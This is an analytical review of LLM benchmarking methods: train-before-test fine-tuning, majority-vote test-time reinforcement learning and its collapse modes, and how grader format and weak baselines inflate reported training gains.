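The models' wide range of sizes is a serious concern. Among those whose developers have published the amount of training data, the most heavily trained model took about 5,700 times as much compute as the least. Large models beat much smaller ones at most tasks, so simply ordering models by size would also produce high agreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within groups of models of similar size.

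| Parameters (billions) | Average τ, direct evaluation | Average τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Agreement rose in every size group, so size differences do not explain the whole improvement. But for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still agreed on only about 64% of model pairs after training, compared with 60% before. Zhang and colleagues reasonably expected lower figures among models of similar size, since size is the main thing that separates the models. However, people choosing a model often have a size in mind already, and for them a ranking on one benchmark is a weak guide to the ranking on another, even after common training. The similar-size results support a more modest claim than the researchers make on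 LM-Harmony, their public leaderboard for train-before-test results, where they tell users that its ranking is "much more likely to generalize to your workload".

Within model families, average τ rose most for Pythia, from 0.25 to 0.88. All the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, so unequal preparation for the tasks cannot explain why their rankings disagreed at first. More probably, many of them scored close to chance, so their order was largely luck until fine-tuning taught them to answer in the required form. This improved the measurement, but it means that part of the overall rise in τ did not come from removing one model's head start over another. The Yi models, which all took similar amounts of compute to train, improved only from 0.25 to 0.30.

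Training every model on the same examples could also make rankings agree by erasing real specialisation, as with the GSM8K results. If one model has learned more medicine than the others and a tester then trains them all on tens of thousands of medical questions, the others may catch up. The medical ranking would then look more like the rankings on other tests, but only because the training removed a difference in knowledge.

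Zhang and colleagues now present the method differently, which partly meets this objection. In July 2025 they wrote that the training was meant to compare models on equal terms, not to improve them, and they recommended making it a "default component" of benchmarking. In the 2026 version they say that the method measures model potential and should complement direct evaluation. Under this definition, whatever a model learns from the training counts towards its potential, so it is not an error if the training erases an earlier lead. But a score for potential then measures something different from a direct score, so testers cannot treat it as a corrected direct score.

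The choice of benchmarks may also have made the method look better. Of the 37 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, the researchers left out five because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them after fine-tuning. Most of those models were very small. Adding the five back would create 130 more benchmark pairs. If these averaged only 0.52, the overall average after training would be about 0.68 instead of 0.76, still well above the figure for direct evaluation, so the exclusions probably do not account for most of the gain.

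They dropped another benchmark, PAWS, because its ranking of models under direct evaluation ran opposite to those of nearly all the others, which they attribute to an unusual prompt. Dropping it raised the average for direct evaluation, so the choice did not favour their method in that respect. A more important omission is seven of the nine benchmarks on which models write their own answers, which the researchers considered too expensive to run and too hard for the smallest models. The results are therefore mainly about choosing between given answers, and are much weaker evidence about long answers, programming or tasks that need tools.

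### What perplexity can and cannot show

To show that fine-tuning did not simply create the consistent order, Zhang and colleagues compared base models' perplexity before fine-tuning with their benchmark scores afterwards. The average τ was 0.78, so the order must partly reflect something the models already had.

This is good evidence that the rankings are not an accident of the training procedure. It does little to address the concern about size, because larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and higher scores, and the paper does not report the correlation among models of similar size. The average τ was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores but makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity predicts those scores less well.

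Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared models of the same size in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, varying the text and the training objective, and then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs of variants, they checked whether the one with lower perplexity also did better after fine-tuning. This was true for only 33% of pairs on common-sense reasoning, 38% on answering questions from retrieved documents and 35% on answering them from memory, whereas guessing would give 50%. If there were no ties, these figures correspond to a τ between −0.34 and −0.24.

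The contrast with 0.78 is large, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Some of the 50 variants had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of only predicting the next token, which could worsen their ordinary perplexity but improve their performance after fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on filling gaps, they could use it to pick the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues' base models had all learned by predicting the next token, so ordinary perplexity was a fairer test of them.

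Even so, low perplexity is not a dependable sign of potential among models of the same size, so it is not enough on its own to establish that train-before-test ranks such models correctly. Neither study ran a more direct check, which would be to adapt pairs of similarly sized models to real applications and see whether train-before-test had predicted the winner more often than direct evaluation.

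### Whether developers could still prepare for the test

A developer who knows that every model will receive the same training before testing can still give its own model extra practice. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) used game theory to study whether the extra practice would be worthwhile. They call the shared training step tune-before-test.

In their model of a leaderboard, the organiser first announces how much common training every entry will receive. Developers then choose how much benchmark-specific training to add. Each developer wants a high rank, but extra training costs money. If every developer starts with no extra training, none has a reason to add any as long as the following holds for each model ranked below first:

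cost of overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

If overtaking a rival is worth the extra training for even one developer, no stable outcome exists (there is no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium). One developer trains a little more to move up, its rival responds, and one of them always has a reason to change how much it trains. Fine-tuning every model on the same examples discourages this because, once every model has had thousands of examples, a little extra practice gains very little.

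Chen and colleagues illustrated this with five Qwen2.5 models on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a pronoun refers to. They fitted curves to the models' scores during up to 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, with eight examples per step. Without first training every model on the same examples, one model could overtake the next with 18 extra steps (144 examples). After 3,000 steps of shared training, it would take at least 384,668 extra steps, or about 3.1 million examples.

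The second figure is an extrapolation to more than a hundred times the training that the researchers ran. The five models also ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so they differed greatly in ability. A model could probably overtake a rival of similar size with much less effort, and developers have the most to gain from overtaking those rivals.

The theory also assumes that a more capable model scores higher at every amount of training. This rules out the reversals reported in *No Second Run*, where a model that started lower could overtake a rival after enough fine-tuning. The theory therefore gives reason to expect less gaming when all models get the same training, but it assumes rather than proves that the resulting ranking is correct. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that the method may make it harder to distinguish a model's ability to generalise from its capacity to adapt during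 the evaluation.

### Choosing the training examples

The training examples should match the test in the number of options, how the model gives its answer and whether it reasons first. Similarity to individual test questions matters much less. In the study of newer and older models, for example, training on reading-comprehension questions prepared models well for MMLU but less well for MMLU-Pro, which has more options.

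Zhang and colleagues used each benchmark's own training set, which closely matches the test's format but also covers the same subject, so the training can more easily teach the test's content. A tester who mainly wants to remove unfamiliarity with the format can reduce that risk by using questions in the same format about other subjects. All the training sets in the study were public, so some models may already have been trained on them. Those models would gain less from training on them again, which is appropriate if the aim is to give every model the same preparation.

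Choosing the examples is harder when the target answers contain long reasoning, because the examples also demonstrate a way of solving problems. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four collections of reasoning examples, using 1,000 from each. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection, and scores on two other sets of competition problems also varied substantially.

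Solution length may be one cause. Wang and Heckel limited answers on MATH500 to 3,072 tokens in their main experiments. If the same limit applied here, the model would have run out of tokens on more problems after training on a collection with very long solutions. The collections could also differ in quality or in how well they suited this model.

This experiment tested only one model, so it shows that the choice of data can change a score but not that it can change a ranking. If a collection lowered every model's score by 16 points, their order would stay the same. The order could change if the collection suited one model better than another, for instance because that model's developer had already trained it on similar solutions. Testers can check for this by repeating the procedure with at least two suitable collections. If the order changes, they should report all the results and avoid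 naming a winner.

### Cost, missing training sets and closed models

Training takes far longer than testing. When Wang and Heckel evaluated a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, direct evaluation took 19 minutes. Fine-tuning it first on the two mathematics collections that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used added about ten hours and made the whole process roughly 32 times as long. Training on a smaller set would take less time.

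Zhang and colleagues argue that testers could save some of this work by using fewer benchmarks, since model rankings agree more across benchmarks after fine-tuning. That is sensible when the models differ greatly in size. But when several models have about 7 billion parameters, their rankings still disagree so much that a tester would need a range of benchmarks.

Many newer benchmarks have no training set. Zhang and colleagues urge their creators to provide one, while Wang and Heckel developed a reinforcement-learning method that needs only one labelled example. Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the companies' fault and hope that train-before-test will give them a reason to allow fine-tuning.

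Some disagreement between benchmarks remained after training. The researchers suggest this may be because LoRA did not fully adapt every model, or because of random error in the scores. Full fine-tuning on a few benchmarks could help distinguish between these explanations. All 61 models date from before 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the study does not estimate how well rankings of today's strongest models would agree after the same training.

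## Using reinforcement learning before testing when there is no training set

AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has no official training set, and creating one for medical diagnosis would require paying doctors to write it. Wang and Heckel developed a reinforcement learning method for such cases that needs only one or a few labelled questions. Most of the training uses the test questions, with their answers hidden.

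### One labelled question, then the test without its answers

For mathematics benchmarks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose one labelled question at random. The model answers it 32 times, and a checker rewards the correct answers. Repeat this for 100 steps. The aim is to teach the model what a response should look like, including where to put the final answer so that the grader can find it.
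2. Take four test questions at a time, without their labels. The model answers each one 32 times. Treat the most common final answer to each question as if it were correct, and reward the responses that agree with it. Repeat this for 300 steps.
3. Score the trained model on the test questions, using the real labels.

Step 2 uses a majority-vote reward. For MATH500, Wang and Heckel drew the labelled question from the easiest of the five difficulty levels. For AIME, they took it from the 2023 contest and ran the second stage on the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025.

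They combined the two stages because each can fail alone. A vote is useless if the model rarely produces a sensible answer, and training on one question can overfit the model to it. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, each stage alone improved results, the second more than the first, and combining them worked best.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Both stages use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that judges each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

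Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then changes the weights in the direction

Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log P(answer i | question)

where ∇ log P is the change in the weights that would most increase the answer's log probability. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely. Full versions of GRPO also limit the size of each change, and many add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

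Suppose 18 of 32 answers agree. Those 18 get a reward of 1 and the other 14 get 0, so the mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 0.496. Each agreeing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5625) ÷ 0.496, or about +0.88, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.5625 ÷ 0.496, or about −1.13. If f is the share of answers that agree, the two advantages are √((1 − f) ÷ f) and −√(f ÷ (1 − f)).

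| Answers that agree, out of 32 | Advantage of each agreeing answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.32 | −0.43 |
| 18 | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | none left |

Both ends of the table can cause problems. When the winning answer has only five votes, the formula reinforces it very strongly, even though such a weak majority is often wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) tries to correct this. When almost all the answers agree, the last one that differs receives a severe penalty. *JURY-RL* (2026) argues that this growing penalty drives models towards a single answer, whether or not it is correct.

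### What one example can teach

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost identical results.

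One problem can hardly contain that much mathematics. Another example that worked well asked for the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do every step except the last, a cube root. The labeled answer was also slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7).

Much of the improvement came from better formatting. Before training, only 60% of the model's responses to MATH500 contained a boxed final answer, and about 40% ended in repetition. Rewarding any response with a readable answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 65.4%. When the reward also required the right answer to the sail problem, accuracy reached 72.8%. Rewarding readable answers alone therefore produced about 80% of that gain. Other models had fewer formatting faults to fix. For example, training on the same sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy only from 40.8% to 45.8%.

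The best MATH500 score depended heavily on which single problem the researchers used, ranging from 45.0%, for a problem so hard that the model almost never earned a reward, to 74.4%. When they changed the label on the sail problem to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes guessed, accuracy reached only 57.0%. With an absurd number that the model never produced, it reached 64.4%. A wrong label did more harm when the model could learn to give it. This is a bad sign for majority voting, because a wrong majority answer is always one the model already gives.

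*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem specially written to cover several subjects works even better. Testers who want to familiarise models with a format should therefore use the same ordinary question for every model instead of searching for the most effective one, because an ordinary question is less likely to teach anything beyond the format.

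### Learning from a vote that may be wrong

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the majority-vote training used in stage two. The researchers sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Without labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the other five models in the main comparison gained 1 to 5 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 73.0% on MATH500, almost the same as with one labelled example, so the two methods may largely have fixed the same problem with its output.

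Suppose the 18 agreeing answers in the earlier case are all wrong, 10 others are correct and the last 4 are wrong in different ways. Each answer in the majority then gets an advantage of +0.88 and each correct answer gets −1.13, whereas with the true label each correct answer would have gotten +1.48. Only the last 4 of the 32 answers get the right reward under the vote.

Zuo and colleagues point out that the rewards are more accurate when the errors are scattered. If the most common of 32 answers is wrong and appears 5 times, 2 answers are correct, and the other 25 are wrong and all different, then those 25 correctly get no reward, and 78% of the rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the correct answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right.

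The 92% figure is less reassuring than it seems because the model was right only about 13% of the time. Giving every answer a reward of zero would have been about 87% accurate, and the model would have learned nothing from it. On any question where the vote is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. The scattering of wrong answers also helps less on multiple-choice tests, where there are only a few wrong answers.

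*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that taking more samples does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. More samples make the vote more likely to pick that answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote of 33 samples picks the right answer about 12% of the time, and a vote of 129 samples about 1% of the time.

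Training on majority-vote labels can help even on questions where the vote is wrong, because all the questions train the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026) found that with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own contribution. Wrong labels pushed the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while correct labels pushed them in a shared direction. In one batch, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the questions with a wrong majority.

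This explanation applies less well to Wang and Heckel's method. They used batches of four questions, but in Wilson and colleagues' main model the shared direction began to dominate only at batches of around 50. Errors can also cancel from one step to the next, but Wilson and colleagues warn that they may build up when training returns to the same questions. Over 300 steps, Wang and Heckel's batches use each of the 60 AIME questions about 20 times. Even with large batches, true labels worked better than votes in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. True labels raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while votes raised it to 77.2%.

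Chance also affects which answer a model settles on. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and found that a model tended to settle early on one answer to each question. When two answers were close at the start, chance in the first few samples could decide between them. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, the models had settled on an answer to 1,792 questions and later switched on none of them. Two runs of the same model could therefore end with different answers to the same questions, so a tester comparing models a point or two apart should repeat the whole procedure.

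### Do the rankings agree, and does the example matter?

Wang and Heckel tested whether their method makes rankings more consistent across benchmarks, as fine-tuning on a shared training set does. They ranked models from five developers on GSM8K, where the model writes its answer, and MathQA, where it picks an option. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks rose from 0.58 under direct evaluation to 0.91 after both stages of the method. Rankings on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, a GSM8K variant with a similar format, already agreed under direct evaluation, and the method preserved that agreement.

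This result is promising, but it rests on three mathematics benchmarks. The rankings could also be consistent without being correct, as with the agreement Zhang and colleagues found with SFT. Memorising the test questions is a less likely explanation, since scores on questions held out of the second stage were almost as high.

The choice of labelled question made little difference. Wang and Heckel ran the method on MATH500 with three different random choices, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score varied by less than one point. They contrast this with the spread of more than 16 points between SFT collections, but those collections came from different sources, whereas the labelled questions all came from the easiest level of one benchmark. Given the wide range that Wang, Yang and colleagues found between single examples, a very hard or mislabelled question could still spoil stage one.

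The learning rate is a bigger concern for fairness. In stage two, Wang and Heckel set it at 0.000005 for MATH500, a tenth of that for GSM8K and a hundredth of that for MathQA. On the medical benchmark, they used one rate for Qwen models and half that rate for Gemma models. A tester with a single labelled question has no validation set for choosing these rates. It is safest to fix one rate in advance for all models, then repeat the comparison with a higher and a lower rate to see whether the models' ranking changes.

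### Diagnosing patients

MIMIC-CDM has no training set, so it is the kind of benchmark the method was designed for. Each case contains a patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, and the model must name which of four conditions the patient has. Wang and Heckel used the version that provides all the information at once, after a small OpenAI model had shortened any section of more than 1,000 tokens. In stage one they used four labelled cases instead of one, so that the model saw an example of each condition.

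| Model | Direct evaluation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 21.9% | 42.3% |
| MedGemma-3-4B | 69.4% | 86% |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also improved greatly and finished close to the score doctors had achieved in an earlier study. A hospital that relied on direct evaluation could have rejected models that needed only a little training on the task.

Some of the gain probably came from the models learning to answer in a form the grader accepted. The grader required an exact match with the name of the condition, and Gemma-3-1B initially scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four conditions. A more tolerant grader or a few worked examples in the prompt might have recovered part of the difference with much less compute. Wang and Heckel did not report either comparison for this benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain required RL.

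The result also does not show that these models can diagnose as well as doctors. The models had practised on the same cases, without labels, before being scored on them. Wang and Heckel also did not test the conversational version of MIMIC-CDM, which is closer to a doctor's work because the model begins with only the patient's history and must decide which examinations and tests to request.

### How a model came to diagnose everyone with appendicitis

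Wang and Heckel also tried the medical benchmark without stage one, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model ended up naming appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its accuracy, averaged over the four conditions, was 25.0%, because it got essentially all the appendicitis cases right and none of the others. Its majority-vote reward was still almost perfect, since its answers to each question nearly always agreed.

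Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for this kind of collapse. A change to the weights that helps with one question gets a reward only from that question, but a change that makes "appendicitis" more likely everywhere can get a reward from every question where appendicitis is winning the vote. If the model has low confidence in its answers, a slight overall preference for appendicitis can tip more votes towards it, which strengthens the preference further. In Ding's simplest case, with two possible answers and three samples per question, a preference shared across questions grows while the model gives its favoured answer less than about 79% of the time, and shrinks above that level.

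Stage one probably prevented the collapse because its four labelled cases had four different diagnoses, so a model that always answered appendicitis would have earned a reward on only one of them. For MathQA, Wang and Heckel similarly rotated the options in the labelled question so that the model could not succeed by always choosing the same letter.

Ding's theory also predicts that collapse becomes more likely with more questions, because each question then has less influence on its own answer while the shared preference still draws on all of them. This fits an earlier finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), where training was stable on 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the reward kept rising while the models got worse. Many benchmarks have more than 500 questions, so a tester could run stage two on a random sample of about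 100, then score the model on the whole test.

He et al. found that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward of this type they tried, and that when it began to fall depended mainly on the model. Training every model for 300 steps could therefore create a difference between models rather than remove one, because one model may still be improving when another has already started to collapse.

Several checks can reveal a collapse, most of them without further labels:

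1. Count the final answers across all the questions, at regular points during training. If one answer accounts for a share s of responses but is correct for only a share b of questions, accuracy cannot exceed b + (1 − s). With four equally common conditions and 99.93% of responses naming one of them, the limit is 25.07%.
2. Compare the reward with accuracy on a few dozen labelled questions, if any are available. A reward that keeps rising while accuracy stays flat or falls is the clearest warning.
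3. Reorder the options in multiple-choice questions, as when checking for a bias towards one letter.
4. Calculate accuracy separately for each correct answer. In the appendicitis case this would have shown one figure near 100% and three near zero.
5. Read some of the responses. *JURY-RL* warns that a model can win the vote by putting the same common symbol in the answer box every time.

A model can collapse even when its answers are varied. When Ding gave a small model a bonus for spreading its answers evenly, the model no longer settled on one answer, but it could still follow other patterns unrelated to the questions. A small labelled set is therefore worth collecting to check for this, even if it is too small to train on.

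### Cost, and tasks where voting does not work

Wang and Heckel compared running times on GSM8K. Direct testing took 19 minutes, and SFT made the process about 32 times as long. Stage one instead added 15 minutes and stage two added 92, for a total of 126 minutes, or about 6.6 times as long as direct testing. However, SFT on a few thousand examples could easily take less time than RL.

The compute RL needs depends mostly on the length of the responses. Whatever the size of the benchmark, stage two generates 38,400 responses (300 steps, with four questions per step and 32 answers per question). The GSM8K run capped each response at 1,024 tokens, and a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens before answering would take far longer. The tester has to repeat the process for every model and every benchmark. Like SFT, the method requires access to the weights.

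Majority voting suits short answers that a program can compare, such as a number, a letter or the name of a disease. Wang and Heckel say it does not suit code, because two correct programs can look very different and agreement between programs is weak evidence that they work. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four methods that reward a model's confidence instead. These methods helped at first, but longer training risked reinforcing wrong solutions. The paper suggests that voting could work for code if there were a good way to tell when two programs do the same thing. If a benchmark has tests that programs must pass, ordinary RL with those tests as the checker is a better choice, as long as the tester keeps the training problems separate from the test problems.

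Wang and Heckel did not try their method on agents, which take a series of actions and often have no single final answer to vote on. Essays and open-ended advice also lack such an answer.

### Later methods without labels

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many changes to majority-vote training, some of which use the votes more carefully. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of answers to one winner discards useful information, and bases the reward on the whole spread of answers. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* rewards an answer only when the majority is clear, and otherwise learns mainly from answers it has reason to reject. Wang, Wang and colleagues make smaller changes to the model when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

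These changes reduce the damage from uncertain votes, but a model that is confidently wrong still gets a reward. Correcting this error requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool, and *JURY-RL* rewards the winning answer only if a formal proof checker confirms it. Such checks work best in mathematics and other subjects where a program can verify an answer.

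*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) addresses collapse more directly. Its method keeps the majority-vote reward but trains only the model's reasoning, not the final answer, so the reward cannot directly make one answer more common everywhere. The paper proves that this removes collapse in its theoretical model.

The researchers designed these methods to make models better at the tasks, but a larger gain does not necessarily help a tester. If a method improves one model's reasoning by 10 points and another's by 2, it changes the comparison that the tester wanted to make fairer. Before adopting any of these methods, a tester would need to repeat Wang and Heckel's checks on rankings and the choice of example, preferably on benchmarks outside mathematics.

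## Checking whether a reported training gain is only familiarity with the test

Papers on training methods often compare a trained model with its base model. If the trained model scores higher on a mathematics benchmark, the researchers conclude that the training improved its reasoning. But the trained model has practised answering in the form the grader accepts, and the base model may not have.

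Under the bias formula, the reported gain exceeds the real gain by the base model's elicitation gap minus the trained model's. Practice tends to bring the trained model's gap close to zero, so the reported gain includes nearly all of the base model's gap. Suppose a base model scores 50 but would score 65 with a better prompt, and the trained model scores 78 with little left to elicit. The reported gain is 28 points, but the real gain is about 13.

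A tester can check for this in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Regrade both models' saved outputs with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer wherever it appears.
2. Look for a better prompt for the base model, including one with a worked example, and give the trained model the same chance.
3. Match the length limits and the number of samples, choose the sampling settings for both models in the same way, and average over repeated runs.
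4. Adapt both models to the task with the same training and compare them again.

Reporting the gain after every step helps identify its source. If the gain disappears at step 1, the training only changed where the model wrote its answers. If it lasts until step 4, the cause is less clear, because the extra training may have taught the base model something.

### Regrading the same answers

Models trained by RL on mathematics learn to put the final answer in a box, a typesetting command that many graders search for. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested whether this habit could explain why such models also improve on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The study used four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair consisting of a base model and a version trained from it by RL. Lyu graded their answers to MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge questions first with graders copied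 from public code, then with a single grader that accepts an answer in the box or in the text.

The trained models led by an average of 22.5 points with the public graders and 4.0 points with the more tolerant grader, so by this measure 82% of the gain was due to format. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead.

The measured gain depends heavily on the grader. For one pair on ARC-Challenge, graders that read only the boxed answer showed a gain of 30.6 points. On the same outputs, a grader that also looks for letters in the text showed a gain of 1.0 points, and one that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" showed a loss of 1.8 points.

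Lyu chose the prompts and decided which graders to use on which benchmarks, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published gain. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. Format also explained almost none of the gain on two mathematics benchmarks when the grader accepted only boxed answers, because the base models already boxed nearly all the answers they stated.

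Regrading may not reveal that a base model has trouble with the format of a mathematics test. In their study of training on one example, Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for correct answers anywhere in the responses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave before that training. It marked 35.8% correct on MATH500, compared with 36.0% for the ordinary grader, so the ordinary grader was not overlooking correct answers in the text. Many responses had ended in repetition, which regrading cannot fix, though a better prompt might prevent it.

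Grading answers both strictly and leniently during training can help separate changes in format from changes in ability. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* A short course of RL raised strict accuracy, which required the trained answer format, from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Another 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The early gain was therefore mostly in format, but longer training also produced more correct answers.

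Trained models can also score higher by attempting questions that the original model left unanswered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a reasoning model of the same size on factual questions. The number of questions without a readable answer fell from 2,492 to 63, but accuracy on the questions both models attempted was almost unchanged, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Some of the missing answers may have been honest admissions that the model did not know, so a paper should report them separately instead of counting every new attempt as better knowledge.

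### Finding a fair prompt for the base model

Putting one worked example in the prompt can recover much of a reported training gain. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any RL, the sail problem with a solution the model had written itself. Its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RL on the same problem. The prompt alone recovered 24.4 of the 28.2 points gained with RL. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered 23.0 of 36.8 points.

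The choice of example also matters. The 7B model scored only 59.2% with four examples from Qwen's own evaluation code, so a tester who tried just those would have concluded that prompting explained little of the gain. RL's advantage over prompting was also larger on AIME 2024, where the model scored 15.8% with the sail problem in its prompt and 23.8% after training.

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked seven widely shared RL papers for underestimated base models. They compared each paper's score for the model before RL with Qwen's official results or an independent standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after RL than the corrected score for the model it started from. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better parsing, worked examples,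 recommended sampling temperatures and longer output limits could have produced the same improvement without RL.

One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported large gains on MATH500 even from random rewards. The paper listed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before this training as 49.4%, but the standardised evaluation found 64.3%. Graphcore Research's review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, subtracts this difference of about 15 points from each gain. This reduces the gain from correct rewards from 28.8 points to about 15, and the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to about 5.

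This correction is rough because it changes only the score from before training. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, and a better set-up might have raised those scores too, making the real gain larger than the corrected one. They also concede that comparing scores with and without worked examples is not fully fair. Their audit shows that the papers had not established their gains, but the training may still have had an effect.

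Shao and colleagues investigated the differing baselines in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards*. They reported that their results held across several prompts. They also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained 7B model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder prompt beat every established prompt they tried, including the one from the standardised evaluation, so even the corrected baseline understates what the base model can do.

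The February 2026 revision of the original paper still reports the large gains, 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, but warns that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Equal settings and repeated runs

The standardised evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested base and trained models on the same software and type of hardware, and used the best sampling settings for each model. It ran the AIME and AMC competition problems ten times each and the larger benchmarks three times.

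Repeated runs matter because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. On the small benchmarks, changing only the random seed could shift a model's score by 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B still had a substantial gain on the larger benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Qwen's developers made the instruction-tuned version, and the other three trained models came from RL on the base model.

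| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3 | 29.0 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 39.3 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 39.3 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 43.8 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 82.9 | 41.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

The three RL models beat the base model by 12 to 15 points on MATH500, so poor evaluation does not explain the whole gain from RL. But they had little or no lead on the newer AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older tests.

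RL added much less to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned reasoning from a stronger model's outputs. Before RL, the model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 in this evaluation. Tu and colleagues retested three of the models trained from it, averaging scores over 32 answers per question, and their results largely match this evaluation's.

| Model | Original report, AIME 2024 | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
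|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |

Here the trained models' published scores were too high, which is a separate problem from underestimating the base model. Chance alone could explain much of the excess. The variation between runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues report implies that the difference between one run of Open-RS3 and one run of its starting model has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. If the two models were equally good, a comparison of single runs would still show the trained one ahead by 10 points or more about 7% of the time.

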